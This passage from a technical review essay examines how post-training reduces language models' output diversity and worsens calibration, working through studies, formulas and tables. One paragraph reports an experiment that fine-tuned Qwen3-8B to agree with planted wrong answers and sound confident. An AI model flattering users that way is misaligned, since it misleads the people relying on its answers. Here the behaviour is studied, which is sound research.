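That is probably only part of the explanation, because the base model's score of 0.23 is remarkably low. The n-gram measure pools all 16 stories and counts how many of their word sequences are distinct, so a story that keeps repeating one paragraph lowers the score even if it resembles none of the other fifteen. Base models tend to repeat themselves in long texts, especially at low temperatures, and Olmo's base model scored higher, at 0.36, on the same prompts at temperature 1. Its four lowest n-gram scores also came on the four tasks with the longest average outputs. Some of the rise to 0.80 may therefore have happened because post-training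 stopped the model from repeating itself within a story.

The third type of measure, which measures contradiction between texts, barely changed for Think's fiction, falling from 1.16 to 1.12. Values above 1 mean that the texts contradict one another more than they agree. This is compatible with the fall in embedding distance, because two stories on the same theme can easily describe contradictory events. A judge model preferred Think's stories to the base model's 97% of the time, so the loss of variety came with a large gain in quality, at least as a language model judges it.

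### Turning off the visible reasoning

The Think models differ from the Instruct models in their training data, but they also write out a chain of reasoning before answering, which might itself steer them towards one answer. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues gave the Think models an empty reasoning section, so they had to answer immediately. If the reasoning was narrowing the answers, removing it should make the answers more varied.

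Their scores show a clear increase in diversity in all three summarization tasks, so their conclusion that diversity didn't recover in any task is too strong. For the finished Think model, the embedding distance rose from 0.161 to 0.323 on Reddit posts, close to the base model's 0.353. On the two news collections, it rose from 0.091 to 0.220 and from 0.092 to 0.167.

The summaries also got worse. Without reasoning, the share of Reddit summaries that a judge preferred to the human reference fell from 38% to 13%, and on one of the news collections it fell from 98% to 50%. Summaries can go wrong in many ways, so much of the added variety may be errors.

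In the other twelve tasks, the narrowing of the final answers largely persists when the model doesn't write out its reasoning. The average embedding distance was 0.118 both with and without reasoning, although distances rose slightly in fiction and instruction following and fell on HumanEval. Accuracy dropped sharply in several tasks without reasoning, by 18 percentage points on GSM8K and 32 on HumanEval. The test didn't measure whether the reasoning itself had become less varied.

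### Fewer mistakes or fewer ways of being right

A model that makes fewer mistakes will usually give less varied answers, and that reduction is harmless. To separate it from real narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues calculated the embedding distance twice on six tasks with checkable answers, once for all 16 answers and once for only the correct ones. They count a drop among the correct answers as real narrowing and attribute the rest of the drop to the removal of errors.

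| Task and model | All answers | Correct answers only |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval, base | 0.349 | 0.333 |
| IFEval, Think | 0.196 | 0.187 |
| MBPP, base | 0.291 | 0.196 |
| MBPP, Think | 0.089 | 0.064 |

On IFEval, the distance among correct answers fell almost as much as the distance among all answers. There are countless ways to write a valid letter of under 100 words, and post-training removed many of them. On MBPP, a set of short Python problems, more of the drop came from eliminating programs that didn't work.

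Karouzos and colleagues put the share of real narrowing at 83% on IFEval and 38% on MBPP. The averages in the table above give higher shares for Think, about 95% and 65%. The tasks rank in the same order either way, but the exact percentages are doubtful. Karouzos and colleagues put the share below 10% on HumanEval and between 57% and 64% on mathematics.

This comparison may also underestimate the narrowing, because the base model often gets problems wrong. Measuring the distance among correct answers requires at least two of them, so the base model's score depends disproportionately on easy problems. Those may allow fewer different solutions, in which case the method would underestimate how varied the base model's correct answers could be.

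After longer training on code, one RL-Zero model solved about two thirds of HumanEval, compared with less than a fifth for the base model. Its overall embedding distance was slightly higher than the base model's, but the distance among its correct programs was only 0.071, against 0.123 for the base model. By that measure, the correct programs had become more alike, and the incorrect ones kept the overall distance high.

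The narrowing also affects how much a user gains from asking the same question several times. Voting, or taking the most common of 16 answers to each GSM8K problem, raises the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80% and Think's from 93.0% to 93.4%. Think gains less partly because it has less room to improve, but gains also differ between models with similar accuracy. In algebra, Think without reasoning and the RL-Zero model trained on mathematics were both about 49% accurate. Voting added 7 percentage points for Think and 15 for the RL-Zero model, whose correct answers were twice as varied.

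### How far the study separates data from method

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the composition of the data determines when and how sharply diversity falls. Think's two teachers are a plausible cause of its large loss at SFT, since a model that imitates two similar sources has little variety to learn from. But nobody varied the number of teachers alone. The Think and Instruct data also differ in their subjects and in whether they include reasoning, the two SFT stages started from different models, and the preference data differed. The evidence is a comparison between two finished training recipes, and the researchers mostly write that data "co-varies" with the collapse.

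The two routes also ended at nearly the same level, 38% and 34%, despite their different data. Karouzos and colleagues take this to mean that data affects the path more than the final level, and that raising the final level would require a different training objective. That may be true, but the comparison covers only two routes, and they share their first round of SFT. A third route with no DPO stage, or with much broader data from the start, might have ended at a different level.

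Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, controlled the data more tightly. They trained models to consistently favour one side in everyday decisions on which cultures tend to differ, such as whether to put personal choice or the group first. They used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4. They also used DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama 3.1. All three methods pushed the models towards the trained side, including on topics absent from the training data. With SFT, models chose that side on nearly all new questions early in the first pass through the data.

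The choice of method made little difference to the direction of the change when preferences were this one-sided. This supports the emphasis on data, but the experiment was almost bound to produce a collapse. Each question had two possible answers and the training signal always favoured the same side, so the data had no variety for a gentler method to preserve.

Dierking and colleagues also found that, as training continued, a model became less able to answer from the opposing point of view when explicitly told to, and often could no longer recognize which answer matched that view. A sample of ordinary answers wouldn't reveal this loss. A weaker KL penalty made it worse, whereas Kirk and colleagues had found that a stronger penalty reduced diversity. These results point in opposite directions, but the first concerns the ability to follow an instruction and the second concerns the diversity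 of summaries.

Model size is another limit, because every Olmo 3 checkpoint in the comparison had 7 billion parameters. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models of about 25 billion and 150 billion parameters at ByteDance and observed that the entropy of responses fell continuously during RLHF. This suggests that preference training can still narrow larger models after SFT. They didn't measure how much SFT had already narrowed the models, so we don't know how much each stage contributes at that size.

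### The chat template as a cause

The test without visible reasoning changed only one element of the prompt format, and the chat template may also reduce variety. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) tested five instruct models on the same requests with and without the template. Because the models stayed the same, any difference had to come from the prompt.

The template reduced diversity in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and task. When Llama 3 8B Instruct completed short everyday stories, the embedding distance was 0.19 with the template and 0.38 without it. Yun and colleagues also asked a model 1,024 times for a random news item. Without the template, the headlines covered sport, health, politics and other subjects, but with it, most were about science. The template reduced diversity in eight of nine tasks for a Tülu 3 checkpoint that had only been through SFT, so the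 effect doesn't require preference training.

They then removed the template piece by piece. Replacing the special tokens with meaningless substitutes restored little variety. Marking the user's and the assistant's turns with plain words restored more, but the bare request produced the most varied answers. With the template, the model's next-token entropy was also lower over the first 50 tokens of the answer. Janus's Python-style prompt had a similar effect on text-davinci-002.

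The template may cause the collapse, or a bare prompt may look so unlike the instruction-tuning data that the model goes back to behaving like a base model. Telling these explanations apart requires a model that has never seen a template. Yun and colleagues trained one using the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and the Tülu 3 instruction data. The first three columns below give embedding distances, and the last two give accuracy.

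| Version | Explanations (ELI5) | Fiction (WritingPrompts) | Short stories (ROCStory) | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | – | – | 26% | 18% |
| Template in training and in use | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 39% | 31% |
| Template in training only | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 24% | 16% |
| No template at all | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 44% | 31% |

The third row supports the second explanation. When Yun and colleagues left out the template the model was trained with, its answers became more varied, but its scores on mathematics and instruction following fell to slightly below the base model's. Much of the variety regained with a bare prompt may therefore come from bypassing the instruction tuning.

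The last row is better evidence that the template itself matters. The model without a template learned from the same data by the same method and kept the gains on both tests, but it gave more varied answers than the version with a template in eight of nine tasks. The increase in variety ranged from 4% to 43% across the six tasks scored by embeddings.

The template could explain some of the diversity loss that Karouzos and colleagues found at SFT, where Olmo 3 first trains on data in a chat format, but it is unlikely to explain most of it. Diversity on the Think route would have to rise by about 160% from its level after SFT to match the base model, and the largest gain from training without a template was 43%. The template also does not obviously explain Instruct's further loss at DPO, since the model had already learned the chat format by then.

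## Why preference training favours typical text

The Olmo 3 checkpoints show when a model loses variety, but not why preference training would reduce it. One explanation is that the people who compare answers tend to prefer familiar-sounding text, and RLHF can turn that mild preference into a large loss of variety. A rival explanation does not assume that raters are biased. Both use the same formula, which describes the model that RLHF would produce if training worked perfectly.

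### The optimum of the RLHF objective

RLHF looks for the model π that maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model π₀. For a single prompt, the solution is

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp( r(y) / β ) / Z

Here r(y) is the reward for answer y, and Z is the sum of π₀(y) · exp( r(y) / β ) over all possible answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof is short. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log[ π*(y) / π₀(y) ] + β log Z. Substituting this for the reward turns the whole objective into

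β log Z − β · KL( π ‖ π* )

The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when π equals π*.

The optimum is therefore an exponential tilt of the reference model, meaning that each answer's probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) compares this to updating a belief, with the reference model as the prior and the rewards as the evidence. Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from the same formula, so what follows also applies to DPO.

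Nobody can calculate Z for a real model, because it is a sum over every possible text. But Z cancels when we compare two answers, a and b:

π*(a) / π*(b) = [ π₀(a) / π₀(b) ] · exp( [ r(a) − r(b) ] / β )

If two answers are equally likely under the reference model and have rewards of 1 and 0, the optimum with β = 1 gives them probabilities of 73% and 27%. With β = 0.05, the value Kirk and colleagues used, the better answer becomes about 485 million times as likely as the other. Real training stops long before reaching this optimum, so the formula shows the direction in which training pushes a model rather than the model's final probabilities.

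### Raters who like familiar text

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the raters' judgments contain a "typicality bias". Psychologists have long found that people like familiar things and judge easily processed statements to be truer and better. A rater choosing between two equally good jokes may therefore pick the more conventional one.

Zhang and colleagues measure how typical a text is by its log-probability under a base model, and add this to the reward:

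r(y) = r_true(y) + α · log π₀(y)

In this equation, r_true is the actual quality of the answer and α is the strength of the bias. (They also include a noise term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels.) In the formula for the optimum, the second part of the reward becomes exp( α log π₀(y) / β ), which is π₀(y) raised to the power α/β. Combined with the π₀(y) that was already there, this gives

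π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp( r_true(y) / β )

Suppose a prompt has three equally good answers, and the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the raters have no bias, α is zero and RLHF doesn't change these probabilities. If α/β = 2, the exponent is 3. The cubes of the three probabilities are 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, and dividing each by their sum gives 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. The entropy falls from 1.49 to 0.93 bits, even though the answers are equally good.

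This is why the effect should be strongest in creative writing, where many answers are about equally good and typicality decides between them. The argument depends on this equal quality, because a reward for probability alone would also favour the endless repetition that Holtzman and colleagues got when they searched for GPT-2's most probable continuation.

The derivation also assumes that the raters' idea of typical text matches the reference model in the KL penalty. In practice that model has usually been instruction-tuned, while Zhang and colleagues measure typicality with base models. If the two differ, RLHF would still favour typical text, but the result would no longer be a simple power of the reference distribution.

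### Why this differs from a lower temperature

Lowering the temperature also raises probabilities to a power and rescales them, and an exponent of 3 corresponds to a temperature of 1/3. But temperature acts on one token at a time, whereas the exponent here acts on whole answers.

In the example, suppose the answer with probability 0.5 starts with "Once" and the other two start with "The". Each first word then has probability 0.5 at any temperature. After "The", the two continuations have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, which a temperature of 1/3 changes to 0.77 and 0.23. The three answers then have probabilities of 0.50, 0.39 and 0.11, with an entropy of 1.39 bits, whereas cubing the probabilities of the whole answers gave 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05.

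Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that sharpening whole answers and lowering the temperature differ in general. When whole answers are sharpened, each answer's probability is raised to a power, and a first word's weight is the sum of the results for all answers that start with it. For "The" this is 0.3³ + 0.2³ = 0.035. Lowering the temperature instead adds the probabilities before raising them to the power, which gives (0.3 + 0.2)³ = 0.125, equal to the weight of "Once". Sharpening whole answers therefore penalizes openings that can continue in many ways. In a two-token example from Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpen Without Search*, answers that start with the less predictable token get 21.3% of the probability when whole answers are squared and 30.8% at a temperature of 1/2.

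Sharpening the distribution over whole answers can change the most likely first word, which changing the temperature never does. If one answer starts with "Once" and has probability 0.4, and two others start with "The" and have probability 0.3 each, "The" is the more likely first word at any temperature, but cubing the answers' probabilities makes "Once" more likely.

This kind of sharpening can be useful when a problem has one right answer, because the model's most typical answer is often correct. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model for mathematics, solved 66.8% of 250 competition problems with ordinary sampling and 79.2% with a sampler that approximates the sharpened distribution, with no further training. When the request is for a poem, sharpening mostly removes variety.

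### How large is the bias?

To measure α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a collection of answers that people had rated separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, the answer with the higher average log-probability per token was rated more helpful more often than chance. The estimates of α were 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5. When an answer went from one standard deviation less typical than the other answer to one standard deviation more typical, its chance of being rated more helpful rose from about 41% to 59%. Across all 28,283 pairs, after adjusting for correctness, the estimates of α were lower, at 0.46 and 0.49.

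These estimates can't be used directly in the exponent 1 + α/β, because they apply to the average log-probability per token, while the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For two answers of 200 tokens each, an α of 0.57 per token is equivalent to an α of about 0.003 for the whole answer. With β = 0.05, the exponent is then about 1.06, a very mild sharpening. Using 0.57 directly would give 12.4. An exponent of 3, as in the example above, would require a β of about 0.0014.

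It is also unclear how much of the measured effect comes from raters preferring familiar text. The estimate of α includes anything apart from correctness that makes an answer both more probable and more helpful. For example, one of two equally correct answers can be clearer or better organized, and clear writing is probably also more predictable. Length could contribute too, because text tends to get easier to predict as it goes on, and raters often like longer answers.

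Zhang and colleagues also checked four other preference datasets against five base models, and the preferred answer was the more probable one in roughly 54% to 62% of pairs. This is weaker evidence, because most of these datasets have no separate correctness ratings and better answers may simply be more probable. GPT-4 made the judgments in one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, so that dataset provides little evidence about human psychology.

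If the bias is real, collecting more comparisons won't remove it. As *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes, a reward model that captured the raters' preferences perfectly would also capture the bias.

### Verbalized sampling

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, which they call verbalized sampling, needs no training. The user asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, instead of just one joke. In a variant, the prompt asks only for answers with a probability below 10%. The idea is that a collapsed model gives its most typical response to any request, and the most typical response to a request for a distribution is a varied set of answers.

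In one test of this, Claude 4 Sonnet named US states and gave a probability for each. Averaged over ten trials, these probabilities were close to the states' relative frequencies in RedPajama, a public collection of pretraining text, with a KL divergence of 0.12. When asked directly for one state, models mostly said California or Texas.

Verbalized sampling made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse, measured by embedding distance. Zhang and colleagues also had people rate pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

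| Task | One answer per request | Several answers per request | Several answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all of the gain came from asking for several at once. A model that writes five jokes in one reply has the first four in its context when it writes the fifth, so it can avoid repeating them. Asking for probabilities mattered more for poems and stories.

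*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no clear advantage for verbalized sampling over simply asking for all possible answers. On simple questions with many answers, GPT-4o reached 92.8% coverage within 100 answers when the user's message asked for all of them, and 77.6% with the original verbalized sampling prompt. But that prompt puts its request in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's message. A plain request placed there reached only 76.3%, so placement affected coverage much more than asking for probabilities did.

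Zhang and colleagues also followed poem writing through the training stages of the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3. The base model had a diversity score of 45.4%. With direct requests, the score fell to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO, which is 23.8% of the base model's score. With verbalized sampling, the DPO model scored about 30%, or 66.8% of the base model's score, so much of the variety was evidently still available to it. However, verbalized sampling uses more tokens per request, and smaller models sometimes write worse when they have to produce several answers and estimate probabilities.

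The same prompt might work whatever caused the collapse, so its success doesn't show that typicality bias was the cause. About 70% of the total drop on direct requests had already happened by the end of supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training. Typicality bias in preference judgments can't directly explain that part unless the judgments shaped the model that wrote the supervised examples.

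### Collapse without biased raters

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, start from the same optimum but attribute the lack of variety to the objective. They argue that a perfectly trained model would often lack variety even if the reward had no bias towards typical text.

When β is small, small differences in reward become enormous differences in probability. A β of 0.001 has been described as a common setting. At that value, if two answers are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1, the optimal policy makes the higher-reward answer about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. Replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus leads to the same problem. A β this small would also make the typicality effect substantial, raising the exponent for the 200-token answers from 1.06 to nearly 4.

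Second, when two answers have equal rewards, the optimal policy keeps the ratio of their probabilities under the reference model, whatever the value of β. Equal rewards are common in RLVR, where every correct answer gets the same reward. If the reference model produces one correct solution 100 times as often as another, the optimal policy does too. This preserves the existing imbalance among correct answers but doesn't increase it, so it is a weaker kind of "collapse" than the first.

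Typicality bias increases the probability of the answer that was already most likely, whereas a reward gap favours whichever answer the reward model scores highest, even if it was rare before. In the three-answer example with β = 0.05, raising the reward of the second answer by 0.1 changes the probabilities from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.17, 0.76 and 0.07.

Random-number tests offer some evidence on typicality bias. In Ansari's test, the instruct models' most frequent number often differed from the base model's, which doesn't fit a simple sharpening of the base model. In the stage-by-stage results of Samanta and colleagues, DPO mostly reinforced the numbers that were already most frequent after supervised fine-tuning. This fits typicality bias better, as long as "typical" means typical of the instruction-tuned model.

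GX-Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment with equal rewards. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to produce a random integer, either 1 or 2, and gave it a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. All but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended up producing only one of the two numbers, usually 1, which the base model was already more likely to produce.

Their formula can't fully explain this result. With equal rewards, the optimum keeps the reference model's ratio of 1s to 2s, so it can't turn a preference for 1 into a preference for 2. The training process itself must have contributed.

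Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, describe how it might. They show that when training simply maximises the average reward, the ratio of two outcomes' probabilities changes over time according to

d/dt log( pᵢ / pⱼ ) = pᵢ · aᵢ − pⱼ · aⱼ

where p is an outcome's current probability and a is how far its reward exceeds the current average. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2 and a reward of 1, while everything else has a reward of 0. The average reward is 0.6, so a is 0.4 for both. The first answer gets a push of 0.16 and the second a push of 0.08, simply because the first is more common, and its lead grows.

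Sinha and colleagues call the collapse inevitable and write that a KL penalty "merely opposes this pressure". "Inevitable" is too strong for real training runs, because the pressure weakens as wrong answers disappear and every answer earns close to the average reward. The RL-Zero versions of Olmo 3 kept 93% of the base model's diversity without a KL penalty, although in one of them the correct programs became more alike.

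Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) use the same formula in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* to argue that a KL penalty prevents collapse. Their reason is that the exponential factor is always positive, so any answer the reference model could give keeps a probability above zero.

This is true only if collapse means that some answers become strictly impossible. An answer with a probability of two in a billion is possible, but users will almost never see it. Juneja and colleagues note that the optimum concentrates on the highest-scoring answers as the penalty approaches zero. How concentrated it is depends on the size of the reward gap relative to β. A gap of 0.1 changes the ratio of two answers' probabilities by a factor of 2.7 if β is 0.1 and by a factor of 7.4 if β is 0.05, and both leave some variety.

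None of these arguments explains why Kirk and colleagues saw less diversity with a stronger KL penalty. Their models may have been too far from the optimum for the formula to describe them accurately.

GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy is nearly the opposite of typicality bias. For every answer above a quality threshold, they replace the reward with one that includes −β log π₀(y), which gives rarer answers a higher reward. In Zhang and colleagues' notation, this sets α to −β, so the exponent becomes 0 and all answers above the threshold are equally likely. In the test with 1 and 2, many runs then gave both numbers about equally often.

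The results for ordinary chat were mixed. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was trained on real user requests with a reward model. The best version of the method made the wording more varied, with an n-gram diversity score of 0.568 compared with 0.514 for the standard algorithm it modified, and it also produced more functionally distinct answers. But the content was no more varied as measured by embedding distance, which was 0.193, essentially the same as the standard algorithm's 0.192 and below the untrained model's 0.220.

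### How many next words are plausible

To see how concentrated real models are, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured what they call the branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens at each step. It is

B = exp( H / N )

where H is the entropy of the whole answer, in natural logarithms, and N is its length in tokens. If a model chooses between two equally likely tokens at each of ten steps, it can write 1,024 different texts and its branching factor is 2. The branching factor is also 2 if the model has four equally likely options at half of the steps and only one at the others.

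Yang and colleagues sampled 50 answers per prompt from base and instruct versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, on tasks that included exam questions, news and stories. The base models' branching factor was typically two to five times that of the instruct models. The gap was widest at the start of the answer, with branching factors as far apart as 12 for a base model and 1.2 for an instruct model. Over five tokens, a branching factor of 12 allows about 250,000 different openings, while 1.2 allows between two and three.

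Changing the sampling settings has little effect on a model with so few options at each step, much as text-davinci-002 kept giving its usual reply at a temperature of 1.4. On science and mathematics questions, Yang and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.6 to 1 and stopped excluding unlikely tokens. The base Llama 3 70B's accuracy fell from 78.0% to 63.5%, while the instruct version's fell only from 78.5% to 75.9%.

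The size of the gap depends heavily on the test conditions. The main comparison used temperature 1 and nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9, so any token with a probability above 90% counted as certain. On the science and mathematics questions at temperature 0.6, the branching factors were nearly equal, at 1.31 for the base model and 1.28 for the instruct model. The instruct models also received their chat template, and Yun and colleagues had shown that a template alone lowers next-token entropy.

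The branching factor usually fell during an answer in both kinds of model, even when the prompt was a string of random characters. When Yang and colleagues replaced the text written so far with random tokens, the branching factor jumped and then fell again. Some of the narrowing within an answer therefore happens because a model is continuing its own text, with or without post-training.

Post-training may mainly teach a model to begin in a certain way, with words like "Sure", and these openings may lead to predictable text that the base model could already write. To test this, researchers let the base Llama 3 70B write answers, but had the much smaller Llama 3 8B Instruct supply a word whenever the base model was unsure. Most of the supplied words came early in the answer, and the base model's branching factor dropped afterwards. Samanta and colleagues similarly found that supervised fine-tuning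 selects a pattern the base model already has.

Yang and colleagues also measured a public set of checkpoints on story writing. Supervised fine-tuning reduced the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and adding either DPO or RLHF with PPO reduced it only to 2.17. In Zhang and colleagues' poems, however, DPO roughly halved the remaining embedding distance. The models and tasks differ, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they fit Gwern's suspicion that whole texts can become more alike without a matching drop in next-token entropy.

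## GPT-4's calibration before and after RLHF

Training that concentrates probability on a few answers may also make a model more confident in its answers to factual questions, right or wrong. The best-known evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published with GPT-4 in March 2023, in which calibration error is about ten times higher after post-training.

### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and compare the two within each bin:

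ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) · | accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ |

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m and N is the total. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 60 with a confidence of 0.95 and 40 with a confidence of 0.60. If 80% of the first group and 55% of the second are right, the gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.15 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence isn't useful. A model that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence has an ECE of zero, but its confidence can't be used to choose which answers to check. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that ECE also depends on how the bins are drawn. The paper also describes the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, with a right answer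 counted as 1 and a wrong answer as 0. The model that always reports 70% has a Brier score of 0.21, where 0 is perfect.

### OpenAI's two charts

The calibration charts in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) are based on a subset of MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Each question has four options, so a single token (A, B, C or D) is a complete answer. OpenAI grouped the answer options into bins by the probability the model gave each letter, then checked how often the options in each bin were correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.007 for the pretrained model and 0.074 for the post-trained model.

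Lost knowledge probably doesn't explain the decline in calibration, because OpenAI found that the base and RLHF models did equally well on average on multiple-choice exams. But the charts compare only the first and last models, and OpenAI withheld the details of the training method, so it is unclear how much of the decline came from RLHF and how much from any supervised training before it.

Including all four options also makes the error look smaller. Suppose a model gives its top answer a probability of 0.94 and each of the others 0.02, and the top answer is right 80% of the time. For the top answer alone, the error is 0.14. Each of the other options is right about 6.7% of the time, a gap of 0.047, so the average error over all four is 0.07. GPT-4's 0.074 isn't directly comparable to errors calculated from top answers alone, which can be twice as high for the same model.

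The error also depends on the model and the questions. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that, on practice material for the US medical licensing exam, answers that GPT-4 assigned an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time.

Developers have mostly stopped publishing such figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports on nine newer models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them.

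### The same test on open models

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, ran a similar MMLU test on six pairs of base and instruct models. They tested each instruct model with and without its chat template. The table shows the ECE.

| Model | Base | Instruct, no template | Instruct, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
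| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Post-training raised accuracy but worsened calibration in all six pairs. On average it added 0.13 to the ECE, and the template added another 0.03.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues say they calculated ECE over all four options, as OpenAI did, but their figures look as if they cover only the top answer. With the template, Gemma 3 4B was right 58% of the time. If it had given every top answer a probability of 100%, its ECE would be 0.21 over all four options and 0.42 for top answers alone, which matches the published figure.

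They also found that instruct models are more confident in answers that appear to be their own. They showed the models the same answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's turn and asked how likely it was to be correct. Average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer was in the assistant's turn, depending on how they asked. To correct for this, they suggest presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking for a confidence.

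These pairs can't separate the effects of supervised training from those of preference training either. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, compared three successive versions of Mistral 7B and found that the DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and SFT versions were better calibrated. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that SFT reduced the calibration error of Qwen3-4B from 0.163 to 0.034, whereas DPO and GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLVR, made the model's confidence less reliable.

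However, SFT can also harm calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report that a 2023 analysis by Zhu and colleagues identified instruction tuning and synthetic data as the main causes of miscalibration. These results can all be true if the effect of SFT depends on its data. Training on short factual answers can teach a model how often it is right, but training it to imitate another model's fluent explanations may not.

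### Why rewards inflate confidence

Pretraining penalizes misplaced confidence. Suppose a model gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.7 on a group of two-option questions, but is right on only 60% of them. Its average loss is −0.6 log 0.7 − 0.4 log 0.3, or 0.696. Lowering the probability to 0.6 reduces the loss to 0.673. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that base models are well calibrated because long training makes easy improvements like this one. They prove that perfect calibration is equivalent to having no such improvement left, but they assume that pretraining makes them all.

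Training on rewards works differently. Suppose a model can't tell ten questions apart, and the right answer is A for seven of them and B for three. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, a model that chooses A with probability p and B otherwise gets an average reward of 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p). This is highest when p is 1, so the best policy is to answer A every time, although A is right only 70% of the time.

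A KL penalty limits this effect but doesn't remove it. If the model starts at a well-calibrated 0.7 and β is 0.2, the optimum from the previous section gives A a probability of about 0.95.

Human preferences can have the same effect. If 70% of raters prefer one of two answers, a well-fitted reward model scores that answer 0.85 higher. If the language model initially gives both answers equal probability, RLHF with β = 1 would raise the preferred answer to 70%, matching the raters, but β = 0.2 would raise it to about 99%. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, call this preference collapse and argue that it carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts too much probability on one letter.

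Leng and colleagues, cited by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, found that reward models often give higher scores to confident responses, whether or not they are correct. But a model that learns to sound sure doesn't necessarily become more overconfident in its token probabilities. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) rewarded Qwen3-8B for agreeing with planted wrong answers and for using confident language. Its ECE on 1,000 MMLU questions rose only from 0.097 to 0.103, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Training lasted only 750 steps, so a longer run might have had a larger effect.

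### When a temperature can repair the damage

The simplest repair is to raise the temperature above 1, using questions with known answers to choose the value. Accuracy stays the same because the top answer doesn't change.

Temperature scaling works when the model is overconfident to a similar degree everywhere. In the earlier example of 100 answers, suppose each question has two options. A temperature of 2.1 lowers the confidence of 0.95 to 0.80 and the confidence of 0.60 to 0.55, and the error almost disappears. But if 70% of the 40 less confident answers had been right, the model would have been underconfident on those, and the same temperature would have widened the gap between their confidence and accuracy from 0.10 to 0.15.

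Xiao and colleagues tested this repair on four models trained with RLHF or DPO. They chose the temperature using questions from three collections, then tested it on other questions from those collections and on ARC-Challenge, a separate set of science questions. They compared it with calibration-aware fine-tuning, which retrains the model on 3,000 questions with their correct answers. The basic version uses an ordinary supervised loss. The table shows the ECE for top answers.

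| Model | Same collections: original | Temperature | Retrained | ARC-Challenge: original | Temperature | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tülu 8B | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
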